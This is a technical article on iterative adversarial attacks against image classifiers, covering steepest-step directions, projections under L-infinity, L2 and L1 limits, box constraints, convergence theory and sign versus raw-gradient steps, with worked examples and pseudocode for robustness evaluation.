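# Step directions and projections in iterative adversarial attacks under L-infinity, L2 and L1 limits

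## The attack loop and the set it must stay in

An adversarial attack on an image classifier makes small changes to a picture until the classifier assigns it to the wrong class. The resulting picture, called an adversarial example, often looks the same as the original to a person. Researchers use these attacks mainly to test whether a classifier is robust. If a search within a fixed allowance of change finds a misclassified picture, the classifier is not robust for that picture, but a search that finds none may simply have been poor. The most common searches repeat two operations. A step moves the picture in a direction that raises the classifier's error, and a projection brings the picture back inside the allowance. Both operations depend on how one measures the size of a change, and the usual measures, called norms, lead to very different attacks.

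### Classifier, loss and gradient

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines a classifier as a function that takes a list of numbers between 0 and 1, called coordinates here, and returns one score per class. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. A colour pixel has three coordinates, for red, green and blue. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, each photograph 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so each has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates. The original picture is x, and the perturbation, δ, is the attacked picture minus x, coordinate by coordinate.

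An attack uses the loss to guide its search, because the loss rises smoothly as the classifier's confidence in the correct class falls. The predicted class is a poor guide because it stays constant under most small changes and then flips. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training lowers the loss by changing the model's parameters, whereas an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss.

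Each entry of the input gradient g is the rate at which the loss rises as one input coordinate rises. For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by roughly g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d, where d is the number of coordinates. The standard attacks derive their step directions from this linear approximation. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all 3,072 entries of g in one backward pass through the network, but the attacker needs the model's parameters to run it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, assume the attacker has this full access. They argue that the assumption is realistic because an attacker who can only query a model can still train a substitute, attack it and use the resulting adversarial examples on the original model.

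### One iteration

Write x_t for the picture after t iterations. The search starts at x itself or at a random point near it, and each iteration computes

u = x_t + η · s(g_t)

x_(t+1) = P(u)

Here g_t is the gradient at x_t, s turns that gradient into a direction, η is the step size, and P is the projection, which replaces u with a point in the valid set, ideally the nearest one. A picture is in the valid set if its perturbation has a norm of at most the radius, epsilon, and every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. The pictures that meet the second condition form the box. The intermediate point u may violate both conditions.

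In a two-coordinate example, the picture is x = (0.20, 0.95), each coordinate may change by at most 0.10, and the loss rises with both. A step of 0.08 in each coordinate gives u = (0.28, 1.03). The second coordinate exceeds 1, so the projection returns (0.28, 1.00). The next step gives (0.36, 1.08), and the projection returns (0.30, 1.00). Here the radius limits the first coordinate and the box limits the second. The attack stays at this point as long as both slopes stay positive. In a real network the slopes change as the picture changes, so the loop recomputes the gradient at every iteration. An attacker who wants a particular wrong class runs the same loop but lowers the loss for that class.

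The loop took shape between 2013 and 2017. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published as a conference paper in 2013, took gradient steps of fixed length and projected any point that left the allowed region back onto its boundary. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a single step that moves every coordinate up or down by the full radius, depending on the sign of the loss gradient in that coordinate. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated smaller sign steps and clipped the image to the radius and the valid pixel range after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, identified the repeated version as projected gradient descent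 on the negative of the loss, a standard method of constrained optimisation. The attack is still called projected gradient descent, although it increases the loss.

### Four measures of one change

Consider the perturbation δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) of a picture with four coordinates.

- Its L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change, 0.4.
- Its L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
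- Its L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.7.
- Its L0 measure is the number of changed coordinates, 2.

The Lp norm of a perturbation is the p-th root of the sum of its absolute changes, each raised to the power p. L1 and L2 are the cases p = 1 and p = 2, and L-infinity is the limit as p grows. L0, which counts changes, is not a true norm, because doubling a perturbation doubles the other three measures but leaves the count the same. Conventions for the count differ. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change adds 1 to their total, but it would add 3 to a count of coordinates. All four measures approximate how different two images look to a person, and Carlini and Wagner concede that no such measure does this perfectly.

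The pictures within a given distance of x form a norm ball. With two coordinates, the L-infinity ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, the L2 ball is a disc, and the L1 ball is a square standing on one corner. With three coordinates, they become a cube, a solid sphere and an octahedron. For equal radii, the octahedron fits inside the sphere and the sphere inside the cube. The positions of the corners matter for attacks. At a corner of the cube every coordinate has changed by the full radius, while at a corner of the octahedron only one coordinate has changed.

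These three balls are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a ball stays inside it. The box is also convex, and so is its intersection with any of the balls. Every point outside the valid set therefore has exactly one nearest point inside it, so the projection is well defined. The set allowed by an L0 limit is not convex. If the attacker may change only one coordinate, the perturbations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), changes two coordinates.

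### What the customary radii allow

On CIFAR-10, evaluators usually set the radius to 8/255 under L-infinity, 0.5 under L2 and 12 under L1, and Scionis and colleagues used the same values in 2026. Image files store each colour coordinate as one of 256 levels, so a radius of 8/255 lets each coordinate change by up to eight levels. The three limits treat an image's 3,072 coordinates differently.

| Norm | Radius | Change per coordinate, spread evenly | Largest change to a single coordinate |
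|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 8/255 | 8 levels | 8 levels |
| L2 | 0.5 | about 2.3 levels | half the range |
| L1 | 12 | about 1 level | the full range, for 12 coordinates at once |

Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker can change every coordinate, but only slightly. Under an L1 limit with radius 12, the attacker can move 12 coordinates all the way from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn four black pixels white in a picture of 1,024 pixels. In a mid-grey picture, each coordinate starts at 0.5 and can move only 0.5, so the same radius lets the attacker move 24 coordinates as far as they can go.

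Each ball contains perturbations that the other two exclude, so the L-infinity limit of 8/255, the L2 limit of 0.5 and the L1 limit of 12 cannot be ranked by severity. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 coordinates by 8/255 has an L1 norm of about 96 and an L2 norm of about 1.7, both well over the limits. One that changes twelve coordinates by their full range meets the L1 limit, but its L2 norm is about 3.5 and it far exceeds the L-infinity limit.

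The radii are conventions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, explains that keeping them fixed allows new attacks and defences to be compared with old ones, and that the exact value matters less as long as the change stays mostly invisible. Other values are in use. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, Scionis and colleagues use 4/255, 3.0 and 40, and *S2O* (2026), a paper on a training method, reports CIFAR-10 results both at 2/255, 0.5 and 12 and at 8/255, 1.5 and 12. Scionis and colleagues also think that testing at a single radius gives too little information. When they ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models under L2 at ten radii, 17 moved by at least five places.

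### Where the box cuts

Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so every attack on images has to stay inside this box as well as the norm ball. The box constraint matters more the further the ball extends beyond it.

The L-infinity ball extends 8/255 from x along each axis. The box trims it only where a coordinate is within eight levels of either end of the range, and what remains is still a rectangular block. The L2 ball extends 0.5 in each direction, so the box leaves between half and all of its extent along any axis. The L1 ball extends 12 in each direction, but the box has length 1 along each axis, so all 6,144 corners of the ball, two for each coordinate, lie at least 11 outside the box. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, draw the three-dimensional version, an octahedron of radius 1 around a random point of the unit cube, and the part inside the cube looks little like an octahedron.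 They conclude that the set an L1 attack must search has a quite different geometry from the L1 ball, and that the ball and the valid set differ most for L1 because its usual radius is so much larger.

Volume would be a misleading measure of this loss because an attack does not pick points at random. A linear function on the L1 ball reaches its maximum at a corner, so an attack that follows the linear approximation and ignores the box moves toward the part of the ball that the box removes. A point drawn at random from the L1 ball of radius 12 changes each coordinate by about one level on average, so the box barely affects it unless the picture has many coordinates at exactly 0 or 1.

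### Two choices, and what a poor one costs

The user of the loop has to choose how to derive the step direction s from the gradient and how to carry out the projection P. Both choices depend on the norm because they have to fit the shape of the valid set. The step size, the number of iterations and the choice of loss also matter, but one can discuss them without specifying a norm.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Images that the model misclassifies without any attack also count as errors. A robust accuracy figure means little without the attack's norm and radius. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that serves as the standard benchmark, to test a CIFAR-10 model that Wang and colleagues had trained against L-infinity attacks. On 1,000 images, the model's robust accuracy was 67.8% under L-infinity,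 71.1% under L2 and 11.3% under L1, each at the customary radius.

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of images for which no adversarial example exists in the valid set. An attack can only estimate this share, and its estimate can be too high but never too low. Finding an adversarial example proves that the model fails on that image, but when the search fails, the image counts as a success for the model even though an adversarial example may exist. For Wang's model, a larger set of attacks lowered the measured L1 robust accuracy from 11.3% to 10.4% with no change to the model.

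The error can be far larger than one point. Defensive distillation, a training method from the mid-2010s, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks and found adversarial examples for every image they tried on the distilled networks. The earlier attacks had therefore made these networks look far more robust than they were. Because the new attacks changed much more than step direction and projection, this case does not show how much those two choices matter by themselves.

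A step direction that suits the linear approximation but changes too few coordinates at a time can use up the iteration budget before the attack has built a useful perturbation. A projection that returns points well inside the valid set, when the nearest valid point lies on its boundary, leaves part of the allowed perturbation unused. For example, the evaluator reports a radius of 12 when the attack has in effect worked with a smaller one.

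For L-infinity, there is decent evidence that the standard choices are sound. Mądry and colleagues started the loop from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and the final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This evidence covers only the L-infinity norm and gradient-based searches. For L1, Croce and Hein found in 2021 that projected gradient descent had no established standard form, and that the versions in use had led earlier work to overestimate robustness.

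## Computing the steepest step for each norm

Under the linear approximation, adding a small vector v to the current picture changes the loss by v·g, the inner product of v with the gradient g. A longer v in the same direction always promises a larger increase, so the attack needs a limit on its length, and the approximation is only good close to the current picture anyway. The steepest step solves

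maximise v·g subject to ‖v‖ ≤ α

where α is the step length and ‖·‖ is a norm of the attacker's choice. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, use this definition and call the whole loop projected steepest descent. The idea is older than adversarial examples. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) traces it to a 2004 textbook by Boyd and Vandenberghe, and some methods for training neural networks now apply it with matrix norms.

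### The three solutions

By Hölder's inequality, v·g ≤ ‖v‖_p ‖g‖_q whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1, with p = 1 paired with q = ∞ and vice versa. The gain of every allowed step is therefore at most α‖g‖_q, so any step that reaches this bound is optimal.

Under L-infinity, each |v_i| is at most α. Therefore

v·g ≤ |v₁||g₁| + … + |v_d||g_d| ≤ α(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) = α‖g‖₁.

The step v = α sign(g) turns both inequalities into equalities. This is the sign step of Goodfellow and colleagues, with α in place of the full radius.

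Under L2, the inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The inner product equals ‖v‖₂‖g‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it is at most α‖g‖₂. It reaches that value when v has length α and points along the gradient, which gives v = α g/‖g‖₂.

Under L1, the absolute changes add up to at most α. Replacing every |g_i| by the largest one gives

v·g ≤ |v₁||g₁| + … + |v_d||g_d| ≤ max|g_i| · (|v₁| + … + |v_d|) ≤ α‖g‖_∞.

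The one-coordinate step reaches this cap by putting its whole length on a coordinate j where |g_j| is largest, so v_j = α sign(g_j) and every other entry is 0. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) list the same three solutions and call the L1 attack inefficient because each iteration updates a single coordinate.

The quantity that multiplies α in each case is the dual norm of the gradient,

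‖g‖_* = the maximum of v·g over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (Leplat, Mayorga and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any norm, the best first-order gain is α‖g‖_* and the optimal steps form a face, possibly a single point, of the ball of radius α.

These gains are calculated from a linear approximation, but the actual loss is curved. For a smooth loss, *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that a sign step or a normalised gradient step of length α raises the loss by α‖g‖_* plus an error of order α². Halving the step length therefore halves the predicted gain but cuts the error to about a quarter, which is the argument for taking many short steps instead of one long one.

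### A gradient with four entries

Let g = (0.8, −0.5, 0.1, 0) and α = 1. The table shows the steepest step for each norm and its gain. The last three columns show the gain divided by the step's size in each norm.

| Steepest step under | Step v | Gain | Gain per unit of L-infinity | Gain per unit of L2 | Gain per unit of L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (1, −1, 1, 0) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.808 | 0.467 |
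| L2 | (0.843, −0.527, 0.105, 0) | 0.949 | 1.125 | 0.949 | 0.643 |
| L1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The L-infinity ball of a given radius contains the L2 and L1 balls of the same radius, so the gains of 1.4, 0.949 and 0.8 cannot be used to rank the norms. The last three columns allow a fairer comparison, and in each one the step derived for that column's norm has the highest value.

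The third coordinate's gradient entry is an eighth of the largest one. The sign step moves this coordinate as far as the first, the L2 step moves it an eighth as far, and the L1 step does not move it.

### The formula between the extremes

For p strictly between 1 and infinity there is a single formula. A Lagrange multiplier argument gives it in a few lines. At the best point on the surface of the Lp ball, the gradient of v·g, which is g, must be proportional to the gradient of |v₁|^p + … + |v_d|^p. Each |g_i| is then proportional to |v_i|^(p−1), so each |v_i| is proportional to |g_i|^(1/(p−1)). With q = p/(p−1), the exponent 1/(p−1) equals q − 1, and scaling the vector to norm α yields

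v_i = α sign(g_i) · (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1).

Multiplying each component of the step by the corresponding g_i and summing gives a gain of α‖g‖_q, which equals the upper bound from Hölder's inequality. When p = 2, the exponent is 1 and the step direction is the normalised gradient.

As p grows, the exponent falls to 0, so every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount and the step becomes α sign(g). As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and every coordinate below the maximum shrinks to nothing. For the example gradient, the second and third coordinates move by these fractions of the first coordinate's change:

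| p | Exponent 1/(p−1) | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 95% | 81% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 85% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 39% | 1.6% |
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.9% | effectively 0 |

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) derived this formula and its limits for adversarial perturbations, for use in training, in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*. If an attacker can add about α‖g‖_q to the loss, a defender can add the same term to the training objective as a penalty. Their printed p = 1 case omits the absolute value and the sign, so copying it literally would select the largest positive entry. For the gradient (0.1, −0.9), that choice gains 0.1 per unit of length instead of 0.9.

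*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows that the perturbation with the highest true loss in an Lp ball also satisfies this equation, with α equal to the radius and the gradient taken at the perturbed picture. That gradient isn't known in advance, so the equation is a fixed-point condition and doesn't give the perturbation directly. A single full-radius step is one round of solving it, starting from the original picture.

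### Ties and zero gradients

The steepest step is not always unique. In the example, the fourth gradient entry is 0, so under L-infinity the fourth coordinate can move by any amount from −1 to 1 without changing the gain of 1.4. Implementations normally set sign(0) to 0, which leaves such a coordinate unchanged.

Under L1, the best step is not unique when several gradient entries tie for the largest absolute value. With g = (0.8, −0.8, 0.1, 0), the steps (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0, 0) and (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) all gain 0.8. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, a 2019 paper, notes that every weighted average of the tied one-coordinate steps is optimal. It gives the equal split as its explicit solution and connects its formulas with the attack code in the software library CleverHans. Exact ties should be rare in floating-point gradients, but near-ties make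 the step unstable. If the two largest entries are 0.800 and 0.799, the whole step goes to the first coordinate, and a tiny change in the gradient can move it to the other.

When the entire gradient is zero, every allowed step has a predicted gain of 0. The L2 formula then divides by zero, so code must handle this case separately. A zero gradient may mean that the attack has reached a peak, but it can also come from gradient masking, where the gradients carry no useful information although adversarial examples exist. Tramèr and Boneh found gradient masking in a classifier of handwritten digits trained against L-infinity attacks. It had learned first-layer filters whose output stays the same unless a black pixel changes by more than a threshold. The gradient at black pixels is therefore zero, but an L1 or L2 attack could change a pixel by more than the threshold and alter the filter's output.

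### Fixed length and ordinary gradient ascent

Two common ways to define the steepest step are to put a hard limit on its length or to penalise its length. The penalised version maximises v·g − ‖v‖²/(2α). For a step of length r in the best direction, this has the value r‖g‖_* − r²/(2α), which is highest at r = α‖g‖_*. Both versions give the same direction, but the penalised step shrinks as the gradient shrinks. Under L2 the penalised step is αg, the step of ordinary gradient ascent. *An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* (Crawshaw, Modi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two versions for training networks.

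Attacks mostly use a fixed step length because, according to Maini and colleagues, gradients at the original images are typically too small for plain gradient steps to make efficient progress. Much of this is due to the cross-entropy loss, whose slope with respect to the correct class's score has magnitude 1 minus the probability of that class. A classifier that is 99.99% confident in the correct class therefore scales the gradient by 0.0001, but this doesn't change the size of a fixed-length step.

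Because the step length is fixed, the attack can keep overshooting a peak in the loss. Suppose the loss along one coordinate is highest at 0.50, and the attack is at 0.46 with steps of 0.10. It moves to 0.56, back to 0.46, and so on indefinitely. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) uses this behaviour of fixed-size sign steps to shorten runs without weakening the attack.

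Ordinary projected gradient ascent computes P(x_t + ηg_t), stepping along the raw gradient and projecting by Euclidean distance. An L2 attack with steepest steps is the same method with a step size that varies as α/‖g_t‖₂. Although all three attacks are called projected gradient descent, the L-infinity and L1 attacks are different methods because their steps point in different directions from the gradient. If the 3,072 gradient entries of a CIFAR-10 image were independent draws from a normal distribution, the sign step would be about 37 degrees from the gradient and the one-coordinate step about 86 degrees.

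### Why the step's norm usually matches the limit's

The derivation does not require the step and the radius to be measured in the same norm. In *Adversarial flows*, Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024) write the iterated sign attack with a projection onto an Lp ball for any p, and an attacker could also take L2 steps inside an L1 ball. Maini and colleagues report that practitioners typically use the same norm for both. There are some decent arguments for this convention.

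If the loss were linear and no coordinate were close to 0 or 1, a single matched step of length epsilon would reach the best point in the ball. Matching also makes the step length easy to interpret, because k steps of length α from the original picture produce a perturbation of norm at most kα. The limit on the norm therefore has no effect before about epsilon/α steps. With mismatched norms, α and epsilon have no such simple relation.

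A mismatched step can also make the attack stall at the boundary. For example, with an L1 radius of 1, a current perturbation of (0.5, 0.5) and a gradient of (0.8, 0.5), a sign step of 0.1 leads to (0.6, 0.6), which projects back to (0.5, 0.5) on the L1 ball. Yet shifting 0.1 of the perturbation from the second coordinate to the first would raise the loss by about 0.03. The matched one-coordinate step of length 0.1 leads to (0.6, 0.5), which projects to (0.55, 0.45) and raises the loss.

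These arguments apply to a single step or a single boundary point. An attack takes many steps on a curved loss, so taking the step with the largest first-order gain at each iteration may not produce the best adversarial image after a hundred iterations.

### How Frank–Wolfe differs

The Frank–Wolfe method solves a similar linear problem but uses the answer in another way. At each iteration it finds the point z_t of the whole allowed set where the linear approximation is highest, and then moves part of the way there:

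x_(t+1) = x_t + γ(z_t − x_t), with γ between 0 and 1.

Because the set is convex, the new point lies inside it and the method needs no projection. If the set is a norm ball without the box, z_t is the original picture plus a steepest step of length epsilon. The two methods are still different attacks, but they can share the code that solves the linear problem, which optimisation papers call a linear minimisation oracle. *OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses such oracles to organise a survey of training methods.

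For example, suppose the L1 radius is 1, the current perturbation is (0, −0.5, 0, 0) and the gradient is (0.8, −0.5, 0.1, 0), as in the earlier example. A steepest step of length 0.2 gives (0.2, −0.5, 0, 0), with a predicted gain of 0.16. Frank–Wolfe with γ = 0.2 moves toward (1, 0, 0, 0) and gives (0.2, −0.4, 0, 0), with a predicted gain of 0.11. Its gain is smaller because it undoes part of a useful earlier change, even though the perturbation had not yet reached the L1 limit. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, a Frank–Wolfe attack under L1 did worse than their own attack, which takes steepest-type steps on many coordinates at once.

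### What convergence theory covers

Convergence theorems usually guarantee a stationary point. For an attack, this is an image x in the valid set such that g·(y − x) ≤ 0 for every other image y in the set, so no allowed move raises the linear approximation of the loss. *Optimization with First Order Algorithms* (2024) proves that for a convex function, which has no separate local minima, the corresponding condition identifies the minimisers exactly. There is no such guarantee for a network's loss. The image with the highest loss in the valid set satisfies the condition, but many images with lower loss may satisfy it too.

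The normal cone at a point p of a closed convex set is the set of directions that make no acute angle with any move from p into the set. *Optimal Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with Constraints* (2026) states the standard result that p is the Euclidean projection of u exactly when u − p lies in this cone. An ordinary projected gradient method therefore stays at x, meaning x = P(x + ηg), exactly when g lies in the normal cone at x, which is the definition of a stationary point. For smooth convex problems, a fixed step size below 2/L ensures convergence, where L bounds how fast the gradient changes.

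When a steepest step v replaces ηg, the method stops moving if v lies in the normal cone, even if g does not. Yang and Lai (2026) give a two-coordinate example in *Manifold constrained steepest descent for smooth and closed-set optimization*. They minimise 2z₁ + z₂ on the unit circle, starting from (1, 0). The L1 step moves the first coordinate inward and the projection returns it to (1, 0), so the method never leaves that point, although moving along the circle would lower the function.

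Projection can even turn a step that lowers a function into one that raises it. *Fully Convergent Projection-based Methods with Momentum under Nonconvex Geometric Constraints* (Lapucci and Scuppa, 2026) gives an example of minimising a function over points with at most one nonzero coordinate. At (1, 0) the gradient is (1, −3), so moving along (1, 3) lowers the function at a rate of 8. For short moves, projection sets the second coordinate to zero, leaving a move along (1, 0), which raises the function. The direction (1, 3) is not a steepest step for any of the three norms, and the set is not convex. But near (1, 0) the set is a straight line, which is convex, so projection onto a convex set can have the same effect.

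The standard attacks cannot get stuck at a non-stationary point if the norm ball is the only constraint, the step matches the norm, and the projection is exact. The L2 step points along the gradient, so the usual argument applies. A sign step fails to change the image only when every coordinate with a nonzero slope is already at its limit. A one-coordinate step fails only at the corner of the L1 ball where coordinate j uses the whole allowance, and the linear approximation is highest at that corner.

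Adding the box constraint changes the steepest step only for L1. Suppose an image has coordinates (1.0, 0.5) and the gradient is (0.8, 0.5). The one-coordinate step pushes the first coordinate above 1, and the exact projection returns it to 1.0. The next gradient is the same, so the attack repeats this step indefinitely and never changes the second coordinate, even though increasing it would raise the loss at a rate of 0.5. The L-infinity and L2 attacks would both change the second coordinate. An L1 attack can avoid this problem by ignoring coordinates that the box prevents from moving in the gradient's direction.

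Avoiding false stopping points does not guarantee convergence, as the back-and-forth between 0.46 and 0.56 showed. *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) gives a convergence theorem for penalised steepest steps in any norm, but only for problems without constraints. Weigand and colleagues study a setting closer to the attack loop. They prove that, as the step length shrinks to zero, the path of the attack approaches a continuous path that climbs as fast as its speed limit allows. The proof covers every p from 1 to infinity if the total length of the path is at most epsilon, so that the projection never acts. Once the projection acts, the proof covers only L-infinity. For L-infinity, clipping the best sign step gives the best point in the overlap of the small step cube and the large radius cube, because each coordinate is a separate problem.

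That theorem has limits beyond the choice of norm. It assumes that the gradient of the loss varies smoothly, which is not true for networks built from rectified linear units, functions with a kink at zero. It also guarantees convergence only for some sequence of shrinking step lengths. Weigand and colleagues explain that this is unavoidable for L1 and L-infinity because several paths can increase the loss equally fast. The theorem describes the path over a fixed total length and does not guarantee that the path ends at a maximum.

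For L2, *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) shows that, with a small enough radius and step size η, projected gradient steps come within a distance of order √η of a local maximum of the loss with high probability. This takes on the order of 1/η² iterations and requires a network width of at least order d^(5/2), where d is the number of input coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 coordinates, that width is about 500 million, up to a constant factor, so the result has little bearing on the networks that people attack.

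The newest work repairs the method's convergence. Lapucci and Scuppa make the search direction return to the plain gradient as the step size shrinks, which restores convergence to stationary points. Yang and Lai compute the steepest step from only the part of the gradient that is tangent to the surface. In their circle example, that part is (0, 1), so the method moves away from the point where it was stuck. On smooth surfaces, their measure of distance from stationarity falls at a rate of order log T/√T over T iterations. Elsewhere they switch to ordinary projected gradient steps, and the boundary of an L1 ball is not smooth at the edges where its flat faces meet.

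## Stepping and projecting under L-infinity and L2 limits

The steepest step is the sign of the gradient under L-infinity and the gradient divided by its length under L2. The exact L-infinity projection takes one line of code, and most of the debate in the literature is about the sign. The L2 step is uncontroversial, but the usual shortcut for the L2 projection is inexact.

### Clipping under L-infinity

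An L-infinity limit restricts each coordinate separately, and so does the valid pixel range. Coordinate i must lie between x_i − ε and x_i + ε and also between 0 and 1, so its limits are

lo_i = max(0, x_i − ε) and hi_i = min(1, x_i + ε).

The valid set is therefore itself a box, with its own limits for each coordinate. The whole attack is:

```
lo = max(0, x - eps)
hi = min(1, x + eps)
z  = a random point between lo and hi, or x itself
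repeat T times:
    g = gradient of the loss at z
    z = clip(z + alpha * sign(g), lo, hi)
return z
```

The function clip replaces a value below lo with lo and a value above hi with hi. Clipping each coordinate of u gives the exact projection, which is the allowed point z with the smallest squared distance (u₁ − z₁)² + … + (u_d − z_d)² from u. No limit links two coordinates, so each term can be minimised separately, and the allowed value nearest to u_i is the clipped one.

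Many programs clip twice instead, once to the radius and once to the range from 0 to 1. The order makes no difference. If u_i is above x_i, both clips can only lower it, and either order gives the smallest of u_i, x_i + ε and 1. If u_i is below x_i, either order gives the largest of u_i, x_i − ε and 0. For example, if x_i = 0.98, ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031 and u_i = 1.04, clipping to the radius first gives 1.011 and then 1, while clipping to the pixel range first gives 1, which the second clip does not change. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) derives the same result from a general theorem about projections in one dimension. The radius clip has to be centred on the original picture x, because clipping around the current picture would let the perturbation grow by another ε at every iteration.

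Mądry and colleagues used a step length of 2.5ε/100 in their 100-step attacks at varying radii. A coordinate may have to move from one end of its interval to the other, a distance of 2ε. A hundred steps can cover 2.5ε, which is 0.5ε more than that.

### What the sign discards

The sign step ignores the sizes of the slopes, and one can measure how far this turns it away from the gradient. The inner product of g with sign(g) is ‖g‖₁, and if no entry is zero then sign(g) has Euclidean length √d. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore

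‖g‖₁ / (√d · ‖g‖₂).

If the gradient's entries are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ. Then ‖g‖₁ is about 0.80σd and ‖g‖₂ is about σ√d, so the cosine is about 0.80, matching the angle of about 37 degrees given earlier. The cosine is lower when a few entries dominate the gradient. It is 0.71 for entries from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, and 0.1 if 1% of the coordinates carry nearly all of the gradient in equal shares. The lowest possible value for 3,072 coordinates is about 0.018.

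*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) treats this angle as a defect, arguing that the gap between the gradient and the perturbation may keep attacks from maximising the loss. This argument is weak for a single step under an L-infinity limit. The angle determines the gain per unit of Euclidean length, but the limit applies to the change in each coordinate. If the largest allowed change is α, the sign step raises the loss by α‖g‖₁ to first order, while a step along the gradient g raises it by α‖g‖₂²/‖g‖_∞. For 3,072 normally distributed entries, the second figure is about a third of the first. Any advantage of the raw gradient must therefore come from the curvature of the loss, the combination of many steps, or a goal other than raising this model's loss.

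### Three explanations for the sign's success

In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) wrote that the advantage of signed over raw gradients had puzzled researchers since its discovery. The first-order calculation partly explains this advantage, but it does little to explain why it should persist after many steps, when a raw-gradient attack has had time to reach the same corners.

Mądry and colleagues gave a practical reason for using the sign, which is that it makes the step size simpler to choose. A sign step has the same length whatever the gradient's scale. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) searched sign steps between 0.2ε and 2ε, but for raw steps they searched multipliers from 1 to about 30,000, because raw input gradients are so small. Scale cannot be the full explanation, though, because dividing the gradient by its largest entry would also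 remove the scale while keeping the relative magnitudes.

Taking the sign also moves the picture towards the corners of the valid set, where a linear function has its maximum. If one slope is a hundred times smaller than another, a raw-gradient attack needs a hundred times as many steps to move the first coordinate as far as the second. Yang and colleagues saw this in a CIFAR-10 model trained against L-infinity attacks. After seven sign steps at radius 8/255, 86.9% of the coordinates had changed by the full radius. After seven raw steps, only 59.1% had, and many coordinates had not changed at all. Olivier and Raj (2023) rely on the same tendency in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*. Their measure of how many perturbations fool a model includes only the corners of the L-infinity ball because, they argue, strong attacks nearly always use the full radius.

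Yang and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of large movements. For a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, the theorem limits the gain from a step to at most a constant times the change in the perturbation. This upper bound implies that a small change cannot produce a large gain, but it does not support their conclusion that larger changes produce larger gains.

Chiang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the strong fluctuations of sign steps help the attack leave poor solutions where the gradient is low. A sign step keeps its full length in a flat region, but this also causes the endless overshooting described earlier. To counter this, their attack multiplies each entry of the sign step by a newly drawn random factor between 0 and twice the average step size.

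Chiang and colleagues tested random steps on the robust models that Mądry and colleagues had released. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy after 20 steps was 47.04% with fixed sign steps and 45.92% with random ones. After 100 steps it was 45.29% and 45.20%, so most of the benefit had gone. On MNIST the benefit lasted, with robust accuracy after 500 steps at 91.91% for fixed steps and 91.00% for random ones. Some of the difference is due to the baseline's step size, since they found that tuning it improved the ordinary attack.

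This experiment counts against the view that the angle to the gradient is what matters, because the attack with the worse alignment was stronger. Random factors of this kind multiply the expected cosine between the step and the gradient by about 0.87, which lowers it from 0.80 to roughly 0.69 for normally distributed gradients.

### Raw gradients with a memory

The best case for dropping the sign comes from Yang and colleagues. They compared the sign attack with two attacks that use the raw gradient. The simpler one adds ηg to the current picture and clips. The other, which they call raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps a running total h of all the raw steps and never clips it:

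```
h = 0
repeat T times:
    g = gradient of the loss at clip(x + h, lo, hi)
    h = h + eta * g
return clip(x + h, lo, hi)
```

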